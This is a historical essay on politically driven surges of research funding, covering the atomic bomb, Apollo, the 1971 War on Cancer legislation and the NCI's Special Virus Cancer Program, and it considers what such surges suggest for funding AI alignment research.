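# Crash funding of immature sciences: the War on Cancer, the NIH doubling, fusion and the lessons for AI alignment

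## What crash funding of an immature science means

Crash funding is a politically launched rise in public money for one research goal, much faster than the field's earlier growth. The United States used it to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War and to land astronauts on the Moon in the 1960s. It later tried it on cancer, biomedical research as a whole, fusion power (electricity from joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does) and a defense against nuclear missiles. Some people now propose it for AI alignment, the research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Politicians who launched the later programs liked to cite the earlier ones. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress to aim at cancer the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon", as Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *Mission Possible?*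 (2020) quotes him.

Nixon's comparison leaves out how much the scientists knew at the start. An immature science is a field without an accepted theory that predicts which approach will reach the goal. Such a field can be old and well funded. Congress set up the National Cancer Institute in 1937 and had given it slightly more than $2 billion before the campaign of 1970–71 began, according to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig 1977), a history of the resulting law.

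### A test that experts can apply in advance

Any field that disappointed its funders looks immature afterward, so a useful test of maturity has to work before anyone spends the money. A field is mature enough for a goal if its experts can name the mechanism that would achieve it, list the obstacles, and show a calculation that puts the goal within reach, and if they broadly agree on these answers. The same field may still be immature for a different goal.

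American physicists passed the test in writing on November 6, 1941, a month before the United States entered the war. The report on uranium by the National Academy of Sciences (1941) named the mechanism: bring enough uranium-235 together quickly, and each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. The sphere explodes if it gains neutrons faster than they escape through its surface, which happens above a critical radius

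R = k √(λₜ λ_f)

where λₜ is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, λ_f the average distance it travels before a nucleus captures it, and k a number near one that depends on how many neutrons each capture releases. Both distances follow from the cross-section, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Measurements then allowed two values for the fission cross-section, 3 or 0.5 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters, and these gave a bare sphere of about 7 or 21 centimeters in radius. A shield that scattered escaping neutrons back would halve the radius. The committee therefore put the mass needed somewhere between 2 and 100 kilograms.

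The committee was just as specific about obstacles. Uranium-235 makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium, and the builders would have to separate it from the rest. The committee judged two methods adequate, the centrifuge and diffusion through porous barriers. Stray neutrons might also set off the reaction before the parts of the bomb had fully met. The committee calculated that the builders would have about two ten-thousandths of a second to join the parts of a 7-kilogram bomb. It expected bombs in three or four years with all possible effort. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, three years and nine months after that estimate.

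Experts can pass this test even when their estimate is badly wrong. In Britain in 1940, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated a critical mass of 600 grams. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times larger, and attributes the error to too large a fission cross-section. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) had assumed 10⁻²³ square centimeters. But the formula was right and a laboratory could measure the cross-section, so their ignorance was very different from that of scientists who don't know what to measure.

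A program that passes can still be expensive and bring surprises. A British committee had warned that nobody could test the atomic bomb's main principle on a small scale, according to the text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science for President Roosevelt, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, according to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). Roughly 80 percent of that went to the factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge that made the explosive material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the scientific center.

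Those shares support Martin and Halina's argument in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project started, and that a crash program is a much riskier investment in a field whose principles are unknown or in flux. Their claim that the project needed very little new nuclear physics is perhaps a little strong. The 1941 committee listed several measurements and trial separators that had to come "before any large sums can be spent", and asked for only some millions of dollars in the meantime. But the committee could already name each quantity to be measured and each machine to be built.

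Apollo, the Moon program, passed even more easily. In February 1961 a NASA working group under the engineer George Low concluded that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required", a finding that Logsdon's *Project Apollo* places at the start of the decision to go. The group's main obstacle was a measurable shortfall in rocket capacity. According to NASA's history *Chariots for Apollo*, a landing required rockets that could send 27,200 to 36,300 kilograms clear of the Earth's gravity, while the planned Saturn C-2 could send 7,000 to 8,000. Engineers could close the gap by refueling several C-2s in orbit or by building a bigger rocket. Low's group expected a landing around 1968 to 1971, for about $7 billion. Astronauts landed in July 1969, but the program cost $19.4 billion, so the engineers, like the physicists, got the date right and the cost badly wrong.

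### Cancer in 1971

Cancer specialists knew that tumor cells multiply without control, invade the tissue around them and spread to distant organs, but they did not know what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one. They were also dealing with nearly a hundred distinct varieties of the disease. Even the panel of experts and business leaders whose report led to the 1971 law conceded, in Rettig's account, that science did not fully understand the nature of cancer. Looking back in 1995, Benno Schmidt, the investor who chaired the panel, said of cancer, Alzheimer's and other diseases under federal study, "we didn't know what any of those things were."

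Congress resolved that the nation should conquer cancer by 1976, the two-hundredth anniversary of American independence. Ralph Yarborough, the senator who set up the panel, remembered experts testifying that a billion dollars a year would bring understanding of cancer's cause and cure within a decade. Nobody offered a calculation to support either timeline. Low's group had arrived at its date by comparing the lift of a rocket with the weight of a spacecraft, but nothing in cancer biology allowed a comparison of that kind.

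Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, said in the hospital's *Mission Possible?* that "putting a man on the moon was primarily a spectacular engineering effort". NASA already understood the physics, he said, whereas cancer researchers did not understand enough basic science to engineer a solution. Thompson had half a century of hindsight, but some scientists had seen the problem much earlier. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared the cancer effort to a Moon landing attempted "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity", according to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*. Sharpless, a later director of the National Cancer Institute, called the 1971 law naïve as well as visionary. He thought the quick success of antibiotics had led many people to expect a cure in five to ten years.

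### When practice runs ahead of theory

The philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies, who did most to bring about the 1971 law, argued that the major diseases killed so many people that doctors should use whatever results existed and not wait for the fundamental science. They could point to childhood leukemia. Before drug treatment, half the children with the acute form died within four months. By the 1970s median survival in many clinics had reached three years, according to Rettig, and doctors had achieved this without knowing what caused the disease.

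The steam engine is the classic case of a technology that came before the science behind it. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1711, and by the time James Watt filed his first engine patent in 1769, almost 600 Newcomen engines were draining mines and doing other work, according to the University of Houston's series on engineering. Watt's separate condenser then doubled the efficiency. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, was firmly established only after 1850, so a rule that theory must come first would have left many mines flooded. *Mysterious Heat*, an episode of the same series, gives the engine much of the credit for the development of thermodynamics.

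Newcomen did have some theory to work from. In his engine, steam condensed to leave a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Natural philosophers had worked out air pressure only in the previous century. Ferguson, writing on the engine's origins, questions the old saying that science owes more to the steam engine than the engine owes to science. Builders could also see quickly whether a pump lifted water, and its owner could weigh the coal it burned, while a doctor testing a cancer drug may wait years to learn whether patients live longer. The engine's whole development took about a century and a half, with no surge of public money. It shows that practice can lead theory where trials are cheap and results are clear, but it provides little evidence about whether a government can speed up that kind of progress by paying for more of it.

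Experts in an immature field can sometimes describe what it lacks, and so know what to fund first. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, no existing method could read DNA on the scale required, and many researchers said so. They also knew that a sufficient method would have to be faster, cheaper and able to read longer stretches. The project therefore aimed first to develop the technology, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* explains. The same essay contrasts it with the European Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate an entire brain on a computer. That project spent €1 billion over ten years and advanced neuroscience, but ended in 2023 without the simulation.

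### The cases side by side

The table compares five funding surges with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The sums for those two projects come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The fusion row is based on *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*, a study of all federal energy research. The remaining sums, except those in the biomedical row, are budgets of the time, roughly adjusted for inflation with a general price index.

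| Case | Dates | Public money (2008 dollars) | Stated goal | Missing knowledge at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $22 billion | An atomic bomb | Exact cross-sections; a working separation plant |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $98 billion | Astronauts on the Moon and safely back | A large enough rocket |
| War on Cancer | From 1971 | About $1 billion a year, with a request for $1.7 billion the next year | The conquest of cancer | What turns a normal cell cancerous |
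| Doubling of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget | 1998–2003 | Annual budget up by about two-thirds after inflation in research costs | A doubled budget, for better health | The causes of many diseases; how many scientists a later budget could support |
| Fusion | In bursts from the 1970s | About $45 billion for all US energy research in 1974–1980, fusion being one part | Electricity from fusion | How hot plasma behaves, and loses heat, in a reactor |
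| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1983–1993 | About $45 billion | A defense that would make nuclear missiles useless | Whether beam weapons could reach the needed power; how to tell warheads from decoys |
| Cancer Moonshots | 2016 and 2022 | About $1.5 billion over seven years for the 2016 program | Ten years' progress in five; later, half the cancer death rate within 25 years | Why tumors resist treatment; which patients a drug will help |

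The word "crash" fits some of these cases better than others. The 1970 panel wanted to raise the cancer institute's budget from $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion in five years, which would have been a clear surge. The NIH doubling came in five planned steps of about 15 percent each and served no single research goal, so it meets the definition only loosely. The first Moonshot was small compared with the cancer institute's ordinary budget.

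Fusion funding came in bursts followed by cuts. Nearly 24 percent of all federal energy research spending between 1961 and 2008 came in the seven years from 1974 to 1980, after the 1973 oil embargo. Support for most energy programs then dropped through the 1980s as oil became cheap again. The Congressional Research Service found that the budgets of the bomb project and Apollo also rose and fell rapidly. Those programs could withstand the cuts because by then they had reached their goals or were close to them, while fusion researchers were still decades from theirs.

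### Grants, contracts and peer review

Governments mostly pay for research through grants or research contracts. Under a grant, a scientist proposes a project and other scientists judge whether it deserves money, a process called peer review. The NIH, the main federal sponsor of medical research, has long relied on it. Under a contract, the agency specifies the work it wants and supervises it. Contracts suit targeted research, which a funder plans backward from a practical goal. In the mid-1950s Kenneth Endicott began using them at the National Cancer Institute for its search for cancer drugs, over the objections of many biomedical scientists.

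The dispute between the two camps was already old. In 1945 medical advisers to Vannevar Bush wrote that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive", and they predicted that progress against cancer would come from unrelated fields, perhaps unexpectedly. A decent reply is that most scientists choose problems they have some chance of solving, and many had avoided cancer for that reason. Rettig compares them to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. Contracts can get researchers to work on problems they would otherwise avoid, but the official who writes the contract needs some idea of which problems to choose, and in an immature science that idea is a guess. Grants spread the money over many people's guesses, but they also let the researchers decide how much the goal matters.

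Up to a point, money can speed up research in any field by letting established scientists work on a larger scale and by bringing in new ones. Eventually, as Rettig observes, the next recruit is less productive than the last. A surge in funding also requires someone to win political support, draw up a plan, hire people, build machines, choose how to pay for results and find a way to measure progress. Often someone later has to restart the whole effort. At which of these steps does fast money help, and at which does it cause problems?

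## How a surge is launched: the National Cancer Act of 1971

The War on Cancer took about two years to launch. Federal funding for medical research had grown quickly for a decade, but growth slowed from the 1968 budget onward. Mary Lasker also lost her best allies in Washington when Lister Hill left the Senate and Lyndon Johnson left the White House. In Rettig's account, she and her circle then added a public campaign to their usual private lobbying.

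A 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a doctor in Denver, helped Lasker settle on a plan. Garb wanted the nation to make curing cancer a goal, as it had done with spaceflight. In December 1969 a committee that he co-chaired bought a full page in the *New York Times* to tell Nixon that he could cure cancer. Lasker's lobbyist, Luke Quinn, wrote the text, which quoted the Boston cancer specialist Sidney Farber. Farber thought that a cure was very close and that the country lacked only the will, the money and the sort of planning behind the Moon landing.

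Quinn, a lobbyist, also proposed the nation's 200th birthday as the target date in his advertisement. A few months later he asked a friend in the House, John Rooney, to introduce the resolution that set 1976 as the deadline for conquering cancer. Both houses adopted it unanimously, and according to Rettig nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) or the scientific community called it preposterous.

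### The Senate panel

Lasker meanwhile persuaded Senator Ralph Yarborough to set up the Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer. The Senate approved the panel in April 1970 and allowed $250,000 for its study, according to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*. Half of the panel's 26 members were scientists or doctors. Lasker and Laurance Rockefeller gave several of the other seats to Republican businessmen, who could head off opposition from Nixon's administration. One of them, the drug company executive Elmer Bobst, was among Nixon's closest friends. The chairman, Benno Schmidt, was also a Republican.

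The panel recommended an independent National Cancer Authority outside the NIH, a comprehensive national plan and a far larger budget. Before the panel met, Yarborough had asked for particular attention to a new agency. The staff director, Robert Sweek, came from the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor program and repeatedly sent the members material critical of the NIH. Even so, when Schmidt canvassed the members in September, only five wanted to take cancer research out of the NIH. He lobbied the scientists in smaller meetings, and by October 7 the whole panel had accepted his draft. It never consulted the leaders of the NIH or of its parent, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

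The panel finished the scientific part of the report in November, well after it had agreed on what to recommend. "We mashed it together, we got it together in a hurry," said Joseph Burchenal, the cancer specialist who supervised it. It listed 103 areas of promise, from virology to immunology, but gave little guidance on where the money should go. Rettig says the panel set its budget figures by picking suitable round numbers. The staff wanted a Manhattan Project run through contracts, while the basic scientists wanted to keep their grants. A large enough budget could satisfy both sides, and one member admitted that "we fudged the issue".

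### Nixon and Kennedy compete for the issue

Yarborough had lost his seat by the time the panel reported in December 1970, and Senator Edward Kennedy took over the health subcommittee and the bill. Nixon's budget officials were then planning another year of tight funding for medical research. But Schmidt, who had already briefed the budget director, George Shultz, joined Bobst in asking Nixon to endorse a cancer program in his State of the Union address. Nixon's staff also saw Kennedy as a possible opponent in the 1972 election and did not want him to get the credit for the issue.

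Around the same time, officials told Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, that he might get up to $100 million extra. Marston and his staff had more or less decided to give $20 million of it to cancer, $20 million to heart disease and the rest to other research. In January Nixon announced the full $100 million for cancer, an amount that owed more to political rivalry than to any scientific assessment.

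### The scientists' objection and the advocates' reply

Many biomedical scientists agreed with Sol Spiegelman that nobody could have planned a Moon landing before Newton. Nixon conceded in his health message of February 1971 that money often could not force the breakthroughs that medicine still needed. At Kennedy's hearings in March, Senator Claiborne Pell asked Marston whether a decade of effort and spending on the scale of the Moon program would have conquered cancer. Marston said absolutely not, because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas". He thought officials in 1961 would have known too little to choose the right projects, and a bigger budget would have funded more of the wrong ones.

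Schmidt replied that he was copying the space program's organization and made no claim that the science was similar. He said that the director of NCI had six levels of officials above him and that an independent agency could make decisions faster. His complaint about delay was fair, but officials at a faster agency would still have to know which projects to choose.

James Holland, a cancer specialist on the panel, did address the science. Researchers had shown that viruses caused cancers in many animals, and he expected definite proof soon that they caused some human cancers. Doctors also had 32 drugs with useful activity against tumors. Farber argued that the cure rate could rise from a third of patients to half if everyone received the diagnosis and treatment already available at the best hospitals. His argument did not depend on new theory, but it supported spending on medical care more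 than a surge in research.

Many scientists privately doubted that cancer research was close to a breakthrough, but the bill's opponents hardly challenged that claim in public and didn't ask Schmidt to justify his budget. Rettig suggests that some of them expected any gain for cancer research to spread to other medical research.

### The fight over the NIH

They fought the separate agency instead. They argued that discoveries useful against cancer could come from anywhere in biology, so separating NCI from the other institutes would damage both. They also predicted that advocates for other diseases would demand their own agencies, and the medical director of the American Heart Association soon told the senators that heart research deserved the same treatment. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate on the panel, withdrew his support for the new agency, and Marston encouraged scientists with NIH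 grants to contact their senators. By late March, Kennedy's subcommittee seemed unlikely to approve the agency.

On April 20 the advice columnist Ann Landers gave a whole column to the bill and asked her readers to write to their senators. Between 250,000 and 300,000 letters had arrived by mid-May, and later estimates of the total came close to a million. Republican senators, afraid of appearing to favor cancer, appealed to the White House for help. On May 11 Nixon proposed a cancer program that would stay inside the NIH but have its own budget and a director who answered to him.

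Senators rewrote his bill to suit the panel and passed it in July by 79 to 1. The House was more sympathetic to the scientists. Paul Rogers, who chaired its health subcommittee, held four weeks of hearings, and the House passed its own version in November by 350 to 5. The compromise kept NCI within the NIH but gave it much of the independence the panel had wanted. Nixon signed it on December 23, 1971.

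### What the law changed

The biggest change was to the budget process. Four or five levels of officials could previously trim NCI's request before the President saw it, as Jonathan Rhoads, a surgeon on the 1970 panel, recalled in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of anniversary statements. Under the new law, the director sent the request straight to the President. The NIH and the department could comment on this "bypass budget" but not alter it.

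The law also created the President's Cancer Panel, three people who had to meet at least twelve times a year and report any delay to the President. Schmidt had opposed the panel because he wanted the director of NCI to have this access to the President, but he became its chairman and, in Rettig's judgment, the most powerful person in the program. A new National Cancer Advisory Board, with 18 members appointed by the President, could examine all of NCI's work, whereas the old council had mainly advised on grants. The scientists won a clause requiring the director to use the NIH's peer review groups as far as possible.

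Congress authorized 15 new cancer centers for clinical research, training and the demonstration of advanced treatment, with up to $5 million a year for each, not counting construction. Rogers also revived cancer control, which meant getting known methods of prevention, diagnosis and treatment into general use. Congress authorized $90 million for it over three years.

The centers were slow to reach the wider public. NCI placed them at institutions that were already strong, so the first 17 were not spread across the country as Congress had intended. In 1976 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also found that the centers had not become the places where local doctors could see the latest methods. Frank Rauscher, who directed NCI from 1972 to 1976, was more positive in his 1991 statement, crediting the centers and their outreach programs with bringing good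 care within 100 miles of 85 percent of Americans.

### The money

Rettig gives NCI's appropriations for each fiscal year. The last column corrects them, approximately, for the rise in consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation (millions) | In 1971 dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $233 | $233 |
| 1972 | $379 | $370 |
| 1973 | $492 | $450 |
| 1974 | $527 | $430 |
| 1975 | $692 | $520 |
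| 1976 | $762 | $540 |
| 1977 | $815 | $540 |

The budget grew three-and-a-half-fold in six years. After inflation, it somewhat more than doubled, with most of that growth in the first two years. Growth was also erratic. The appropriation rose by 62 percent in 1972, 7 percent in 1974 and 31 percent in 1975, which must have made it hard to plan laboratories or careers. Marston had warned in December 1970 that doubling the budget in one year would probably overload facilities and trained people.

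NCI also could not count on receiving all the money Congress voted, because the Nixon administration impounded, or refused to spend, some of it. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974), Congress appropriated $552 million for 1974, and impoundment reduced this to $528 million. The courts then forced the administration to release money it had held back from 1973, which raised NCI's total for 1974 to $589 million.

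Even with the bypass budget, the White House budget office cut NCI's request for 1975 from $750 million to $600 million. Congress restored some of the difference. James Kelly, a former comptroller of the health department, had told senators in 1971 that no agency could be set up to determine its own budget.

Rettig's figures partly support the critics who feared that cancer research would gain at the expense of other research, though Memorial Sloan Kettering says those critics were wrong. Between 1971 and 1976, NCI's share of the NIH research budget rose from about 20 to 35 percent. The other institutes together gained roughly 8 percent after inflation, but the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the one most closely tied to basic biology, lost about a sixth of its purchasing power. Schmidt and Rauscher lobbied for more money for the rest of the NIH, and nobody can know what Congress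 would have given it without the cancer campaign.

### Who promised a cure

The people campaigning for the money made the boldest promises. Farber told the senators that the right effort would make "vast inroads" in a fairly short time. The Senate committee reported a consensus among cancer researchers that they were close to understanding the cancer cell. Government scientists were more careful. Edward David, Nixon's science adviser, said that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years, and the Surgeon General warned that the length of the wait was unknown. The law set no date for a cure.

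Vincent DeVita, who directed NCI in the 1980s, wrote in 1991 that the 1976 date had been too optimistic "and everyone knew that". Perhaps the experts did, but they did not object when Congress adopted it, and Nixon recalled in the same collection that "we had high hopes" of soon finding a complete cure. In his 1977 report to the President, Schmidt wrote, "We are, in truth, profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer," much as the law's opponents had argued six years earlier.

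### Fifty years of results, and who deserves the credit

Much of the later progress came from basic biology. DeVita estimated that in the 1980s NCI had about a quarter of the NIH budget but paid for half of the country's research in molecular biology. Craig Thompson of Memorial Sloan Kettering cited the discovery, within ten years of the law, that normal human cells carry genes that can cause cancer. He also credited research funded under the law with producing the tools behind immunotherapy, which turns the immune system against tumors. By 2020 a third of cancer patients were receiving some form of immunotherapy, and doctors could cure more than half of patients with metastatic melanoma, a skin cancer that has spread.

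These judges are hardly neutral, since they ran the program or worked at institutions that gained from it. Rhoads gave the program less credit, noting that much of the progress against Hodgkin's disease and leukemia came just before the law and generated much of the enthusiasm for it. He also recalled fears that the money would be wasted on hit-or-miss drug trials, and he praised NCI's leaders for putting most of it into research on how cells grow and become cancerous. If he is right, the surge succeeded largely because they spent the money on gaining the knowledge that the law's opponents had said was missing.

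Accounts of how the law came about differ as well. The Lasker Foundation's *Catalyst for the National Cancer Act* credits Lasker with the novel idea that sustained public funding could eradicate a single deadly disease. The idea was older, since a senator had asked for federal money to fight cancer in 1928, nine years before NCI existed. Rettig also puts Lasker first, but he gives nearly as much weight to Schmidt's skill as a negotiator and to confusion on the other side, where Nixon's administration changed its position several times in 1971 and the scientists argued mostly from anecdotes.

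## Planning research around an unproven cause: the Special Virus Cancer Program

When Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, the NCI had already been running one part of cancer research like a space program for seven years. Its Special Virus Cancer Program aimed to find a virus that causes cancer in people and make a vaccine against it, though nobody had shown that such a virus existed. In an interview with the Cancer History Project, the historian Robin Scheffler compared the effort to a Moonshot whose engineers were aiming at a planet that people "couldn't agree was even out there."

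### Why viruses looked promising

In 1911 Peyton Rous, a pathologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, reported that he could pass a tumor from one chicken to another without passing on any cells. He ground up the tumor, pushed it through filters fine enough to hold back bacteria, and gave the fluid to healthy birds, which then developed tumors. Many scientists refused to accept bird tumors as a model of human cancer, according to *Avian Models for Human Carcinogenesis*, and doctors could see that people did not catch cancer from each other. The experts who advised the new NCI on its research in 1938 left viruses out altogether, according to Carl Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. Baker helped plan the virus program and later directed the NCI, so his history is partly a defense.

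Interest returned in 1953, when other laboratories confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a virus could cause leukemia in mice. Soon afterward, Sarah Stewart and Bernice Eddy isolated a mouse virus that produced 23 kinds of tumor in hamsters. In Africa, the surgeon Denis Burkitt mapped cases of a fast-growing lymphoma in children, and his map resembled a map of infectious diseases. Colleagues flew tumor tissue to London, where Anthony Epstein and Yvonne Barr saw what might be virus particles under the electron microscope.

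The polio vaccine made a large program seem practical. The March of Dimes, a charity, had pushed hard for the vaccine and got it much sooner than most experts had predicted. Scheffler says that people at the NCI talked about this example all the time. The vaccine's success also left many polio virologists needing a new problem, and some took up tumor viruses.

Evidence from human patients was much weaker. In July 1964 Kenneth Endicott, the director of the NCI, set out the best of it in a request for more money. Researchers had found particles resembling mouse leukemia virus in the blood plasma of 8 children with leukemia, out of more than 50 tested, and in none of 86 healthy people. But a virus might thrive in children who were already ill without having caused their illness. Epstein had also injected monkeys with cells from Burkitt's lymphoma, and two of the first three he examined seemed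 to have developed the disease. But he then found similar bone marrow damage in uninjected monkeys.

That same month Robert Miller, the NCI's chief of epidemiology, warned in print that despite impressive laboratory results, studies of patients had produced no convincing evidence of "a virus-like spread of leukemia in man." Baker concedes that his colleagues paid too little attention to his warning. Scheffler searched medical journals and congressional testimony for the discovery or scientific agreement that had justified the program and found neither. For every advocate he found several prominent skeptics. Baker's strongest argument at the time was urgency, and at meetings he liked to count off how many people had died of cancer in the last few minutes.

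### The Convergence Technique

Congress granted the extra $10 million. Endicott then told Baker and Louis Carrese, who had been urging better planning, to show him a plan for spending it. They and the virologist Frank Rauscher put aside other work for three weeks to write one, as Baker recalled in an oral history published by The Cancer Letter.

Carrese and Baker started from the network charts that managers used for the Polaris missile and for large construction projects. These charts show how long each task should take and which other tasks have to wait for it, so that managers can see which delays will hold up the whole project. Nobody could estimate times and costs that closely for research, so the two men kept the boxes and arrows but built their version, the Convergence Technique, around "decision points". For each one, they wrote down the decision, the criteria for making it and the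 information those criteria required. In 1965 they added "monitoring points", at which managers had to ask whether the plan itself needed to change.

The plan rested on a written assumption that a virus was an "indispensable element for the induction of at least one kind of human leukemia". The work then had four phases:

1. Find candidate viruses and get them to multiply in the laboratory.
2. Produce large quantities of purified virus and of antibodies against it.
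3. Prove that the virus causes leukemia in people, and develop a vaccine.
4. Test the vaccine in the field.

The program put mass production of viruses before proof that they caused human cancer. The planners chose this order because researchers needed a lot of virus to study its effects, and because preparing for every stage at once would save years if the assumption was right. If it was wrong, the NCI would have paid to mass-produce the wrong viruses.

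The managers would have had difficulty knowing that their premise was wrong. An earlier NCI task force on human cancer viruses had admitted in February 1963 that several years of failure would not prove that leukemia viruses did not exist, but would only "call for a reevaluation". Managers could hold one at a monitoring point, but they could always extend a search that had found nothing. Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute had told the task force at its first meeting that it might be a mistake to suggest there was a systematic way to discover the unknown.

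By June 1965 the staff had signed 48 contracts worth about $9.5 million. The budget sent to Congress had included $1 million for epidemiology and related field work, but epidemiology received a single contract for $31,000. Epidemiology, Miller's field, was best placed to test whether leukemia spread among people like an infection. Another $2.3 million went to research on leukemia in animals, partly to find out whether people could catch it from cattle or pets.

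### What the program cost

The program's budget reached $36 million in fiscal 1971 and $49 million the following year, according to *Special Virus Cancer Program* (Wade, 1971), an investigation for *Science*. A committee that later reviewed the program compared its fiscal 1972 contracts with ordinary virology grants. The averages in the last column follow from the committee's totals.

| Fiscal 1972 | Awards | Total | Average award |
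|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts from the virus program | 131 | $42 million | $320,000 |
| Other virology grants from the NCI | 100 | $7 million | $70,000 |
| All virology grants from the NIH | 2,000 | $120 million | $60,000 |

Some of the contracts paid for breeding animals or growing viruses in bulk, which costs more than a typical experiment. Even so, six times as much NCI money was available to virologists for work on cancer inside the program as outside it.

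The whole program is sometimes said to have cost $6 billion. That can't be in dollars of the time, because Congress appropriated only about $4.5 billion for the entire NCI between fiscal 1968 and 1977. The figure looks high even in today's dollars. The program ran for fourteen years, from 1964 to 1978, and its 1972 budget would be worth nearly $400 million now. Fourteen years at that level would come to about $5.5 billion, but budgets were much smaller for the first half of the program, so the later ones would have had to grow a great deal for the total to reach $6 billion.

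### Three human cancer viruses in six months

In July 1971 Leon Dmochowski's laboratory at the M. D. Anderson Institute in Houston announced that it had isolated a probable human cancer virus. The program had paid the institute about $2.7 million since 1965. Robert Huebner, who ran one of the program's three branches, wanted a sample. According to Wade, Huebner reportedly wrote to Baker that with so many people dying of cancer, Dmochowski should not be allowed to sit on his virus. Laboratories allied with Huebner and George Todaro, another branch chief, soon concluded that the virus was a mouse virus contaminating the cells. Independent tests then cast some doubt on that conclusion.

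In December scientists at the University of Southern California, who held a $1.6 million contract from Huebner, announced a second candidate virus. They had grown human cancer cells in cats, so their rivals called it a cat virus. A team at Georgetown University, under contract to a different part of the program, responded by announcing a third. Both teams announced their findings before publishing them in a scientific journal.

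Contamination was an old problem. In 1963 an NCI contractor had tested 102 cell cultures and found a quarter of them contaminated, and two-thirds of the laboratories that sent samples had sent at least one contaminated culture. Cells grown in an animal, or beside animal cells, can easily pick up the animal's viruses. But even a virus that did come from human cells would have been weak evidence of what caused a tumor. Biologists already knew that healthy mice and chickens inherit the genes for making certain viruses, and if people do too, a tumor could contain such a virus without having been caused by it. Several virologists told Wade that the search had become more of a political goal than a scientific one.

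None of the three became an accepted human cancer virus. The program's managers could at least have agreed on the minimum evidence needed for an announcement, as Wade suggested. A plan built around decision points would have been a natural place to record it.

### Who reviewed the contracts

In 1962 Endicott had abolished the NCI's panels of outside consultants because President Kennedy was worried about conflicts of interest. Committees of NCI staff took over reviewing contracts. The virus program brought outsiders back. When it began, 32 of the 59 members of its review panels came from outside the institute.

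Panel members had little power to stop a contract. Two members of one panel described its voting rules to Wade. Members had to justify a vote against in writing, but not a vote in favor, and an abstention counted with the majority. They often received the documents on the morning of the meeting and had to read them while listening. The chairman could usually count on the votes of the NCI staff.

Many of the outsiders also depended on the program for money. Of the nine members of Huebner's panel, five held contracts worth a total of $1.34 million from the part of the program he ran, and a sixth had an $800,000 contract from another part. Two more worked for the NCI. Wade counted only one independent member, Wallace Rowe of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

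Scientists who review NIH grants usually hold NIH grants themselves, because in a small field the people who know enough to judge the work are often the ones doing it. But a grant reviewer did not owe his own funding to the official whose projects he was judging. The program's three branch chiefs also controlled unusually large sums for individuals. Huebner, Todaro and Robert Manaker each had between $6 million and $9 million a year, while the entire NIH panel for virology grants had about $6 million.

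Almost all of Wade's witnesses asked him not to name them, and many said they were afraid of losing funds. Most also belonged to an academic community that disliked contracts on principle. Their description of the voting, which two people confirmed, is therefore better evidence than their opinion that much of the research was mediocre. Some admitted that the research had improved in the previous two years, as the program recruited better scientists and other funding became scarce.

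### The Zinder report

Complaints like these led the National Cancer Advisory Board to appoint a committee of nine scientists under the geneticist Norton Zinder. The committee's findings, which The Cancer Letter reported in March 1974, largely supported Wade's account. Panel members generally held generous contracts, and new members tended to get them. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their work. The program's goals had become "fuzzy" after 1964 while its funds kept growing, and the program seemed to the committee to have become "an end in itself".

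The committee also objected that so much money reached only a small fraction of the scientists who could have used it. It blamed some of the poor research on the almost automatic renewal of contracts. Well-qualified virologists could not get certain laboratory materials because they worked outside the program.

Zinder's group wanted the NCI to end every existing contract within three years and open the program to all applicants, including the current contractors. It asked for new review panels with a majority of outsiders, most of whom would at first be people with no part in the program. The panels could reject proposals, and officials would have to state a reason to overrule them. The advisory board accepted the report and appointed some of its members to make sure the NCI carried it out.

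The committee agreed with the program on the science. It considered the amount spent on virology appropriate and the reasons for studying viruses in human cancer "well founded". It thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, and said most scientists agreed. It also wanted to keep the central supply of viruses, cells and animals, along with screening work that was necessary but would never have won a grant. It thought the NCI had been reasonable to start the program, but had then let the people who profited from it decide how long to continue it.

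### The cancers that infections do cause

The program ended in 1978 without finding a general cancer virus or producing a vaccine. But Zinder's committee was right about "some human cancers". The International Agency for Research on Cancer attributed about 13 percent of new cancers worldwide in 2018 to infections, and the largest infectious cause was a stomach bacterium.

By the late 1960s the program's leaders had placed most of their hopes in retroviruses, which carry their genes as RNA and copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect. In 1980 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI identified the first retrovirus known to cause a human cancer, a form of leukemia. Human papillomavirus (HPV) and hepatitis B, which cause far more cancers, belong to other virus families.

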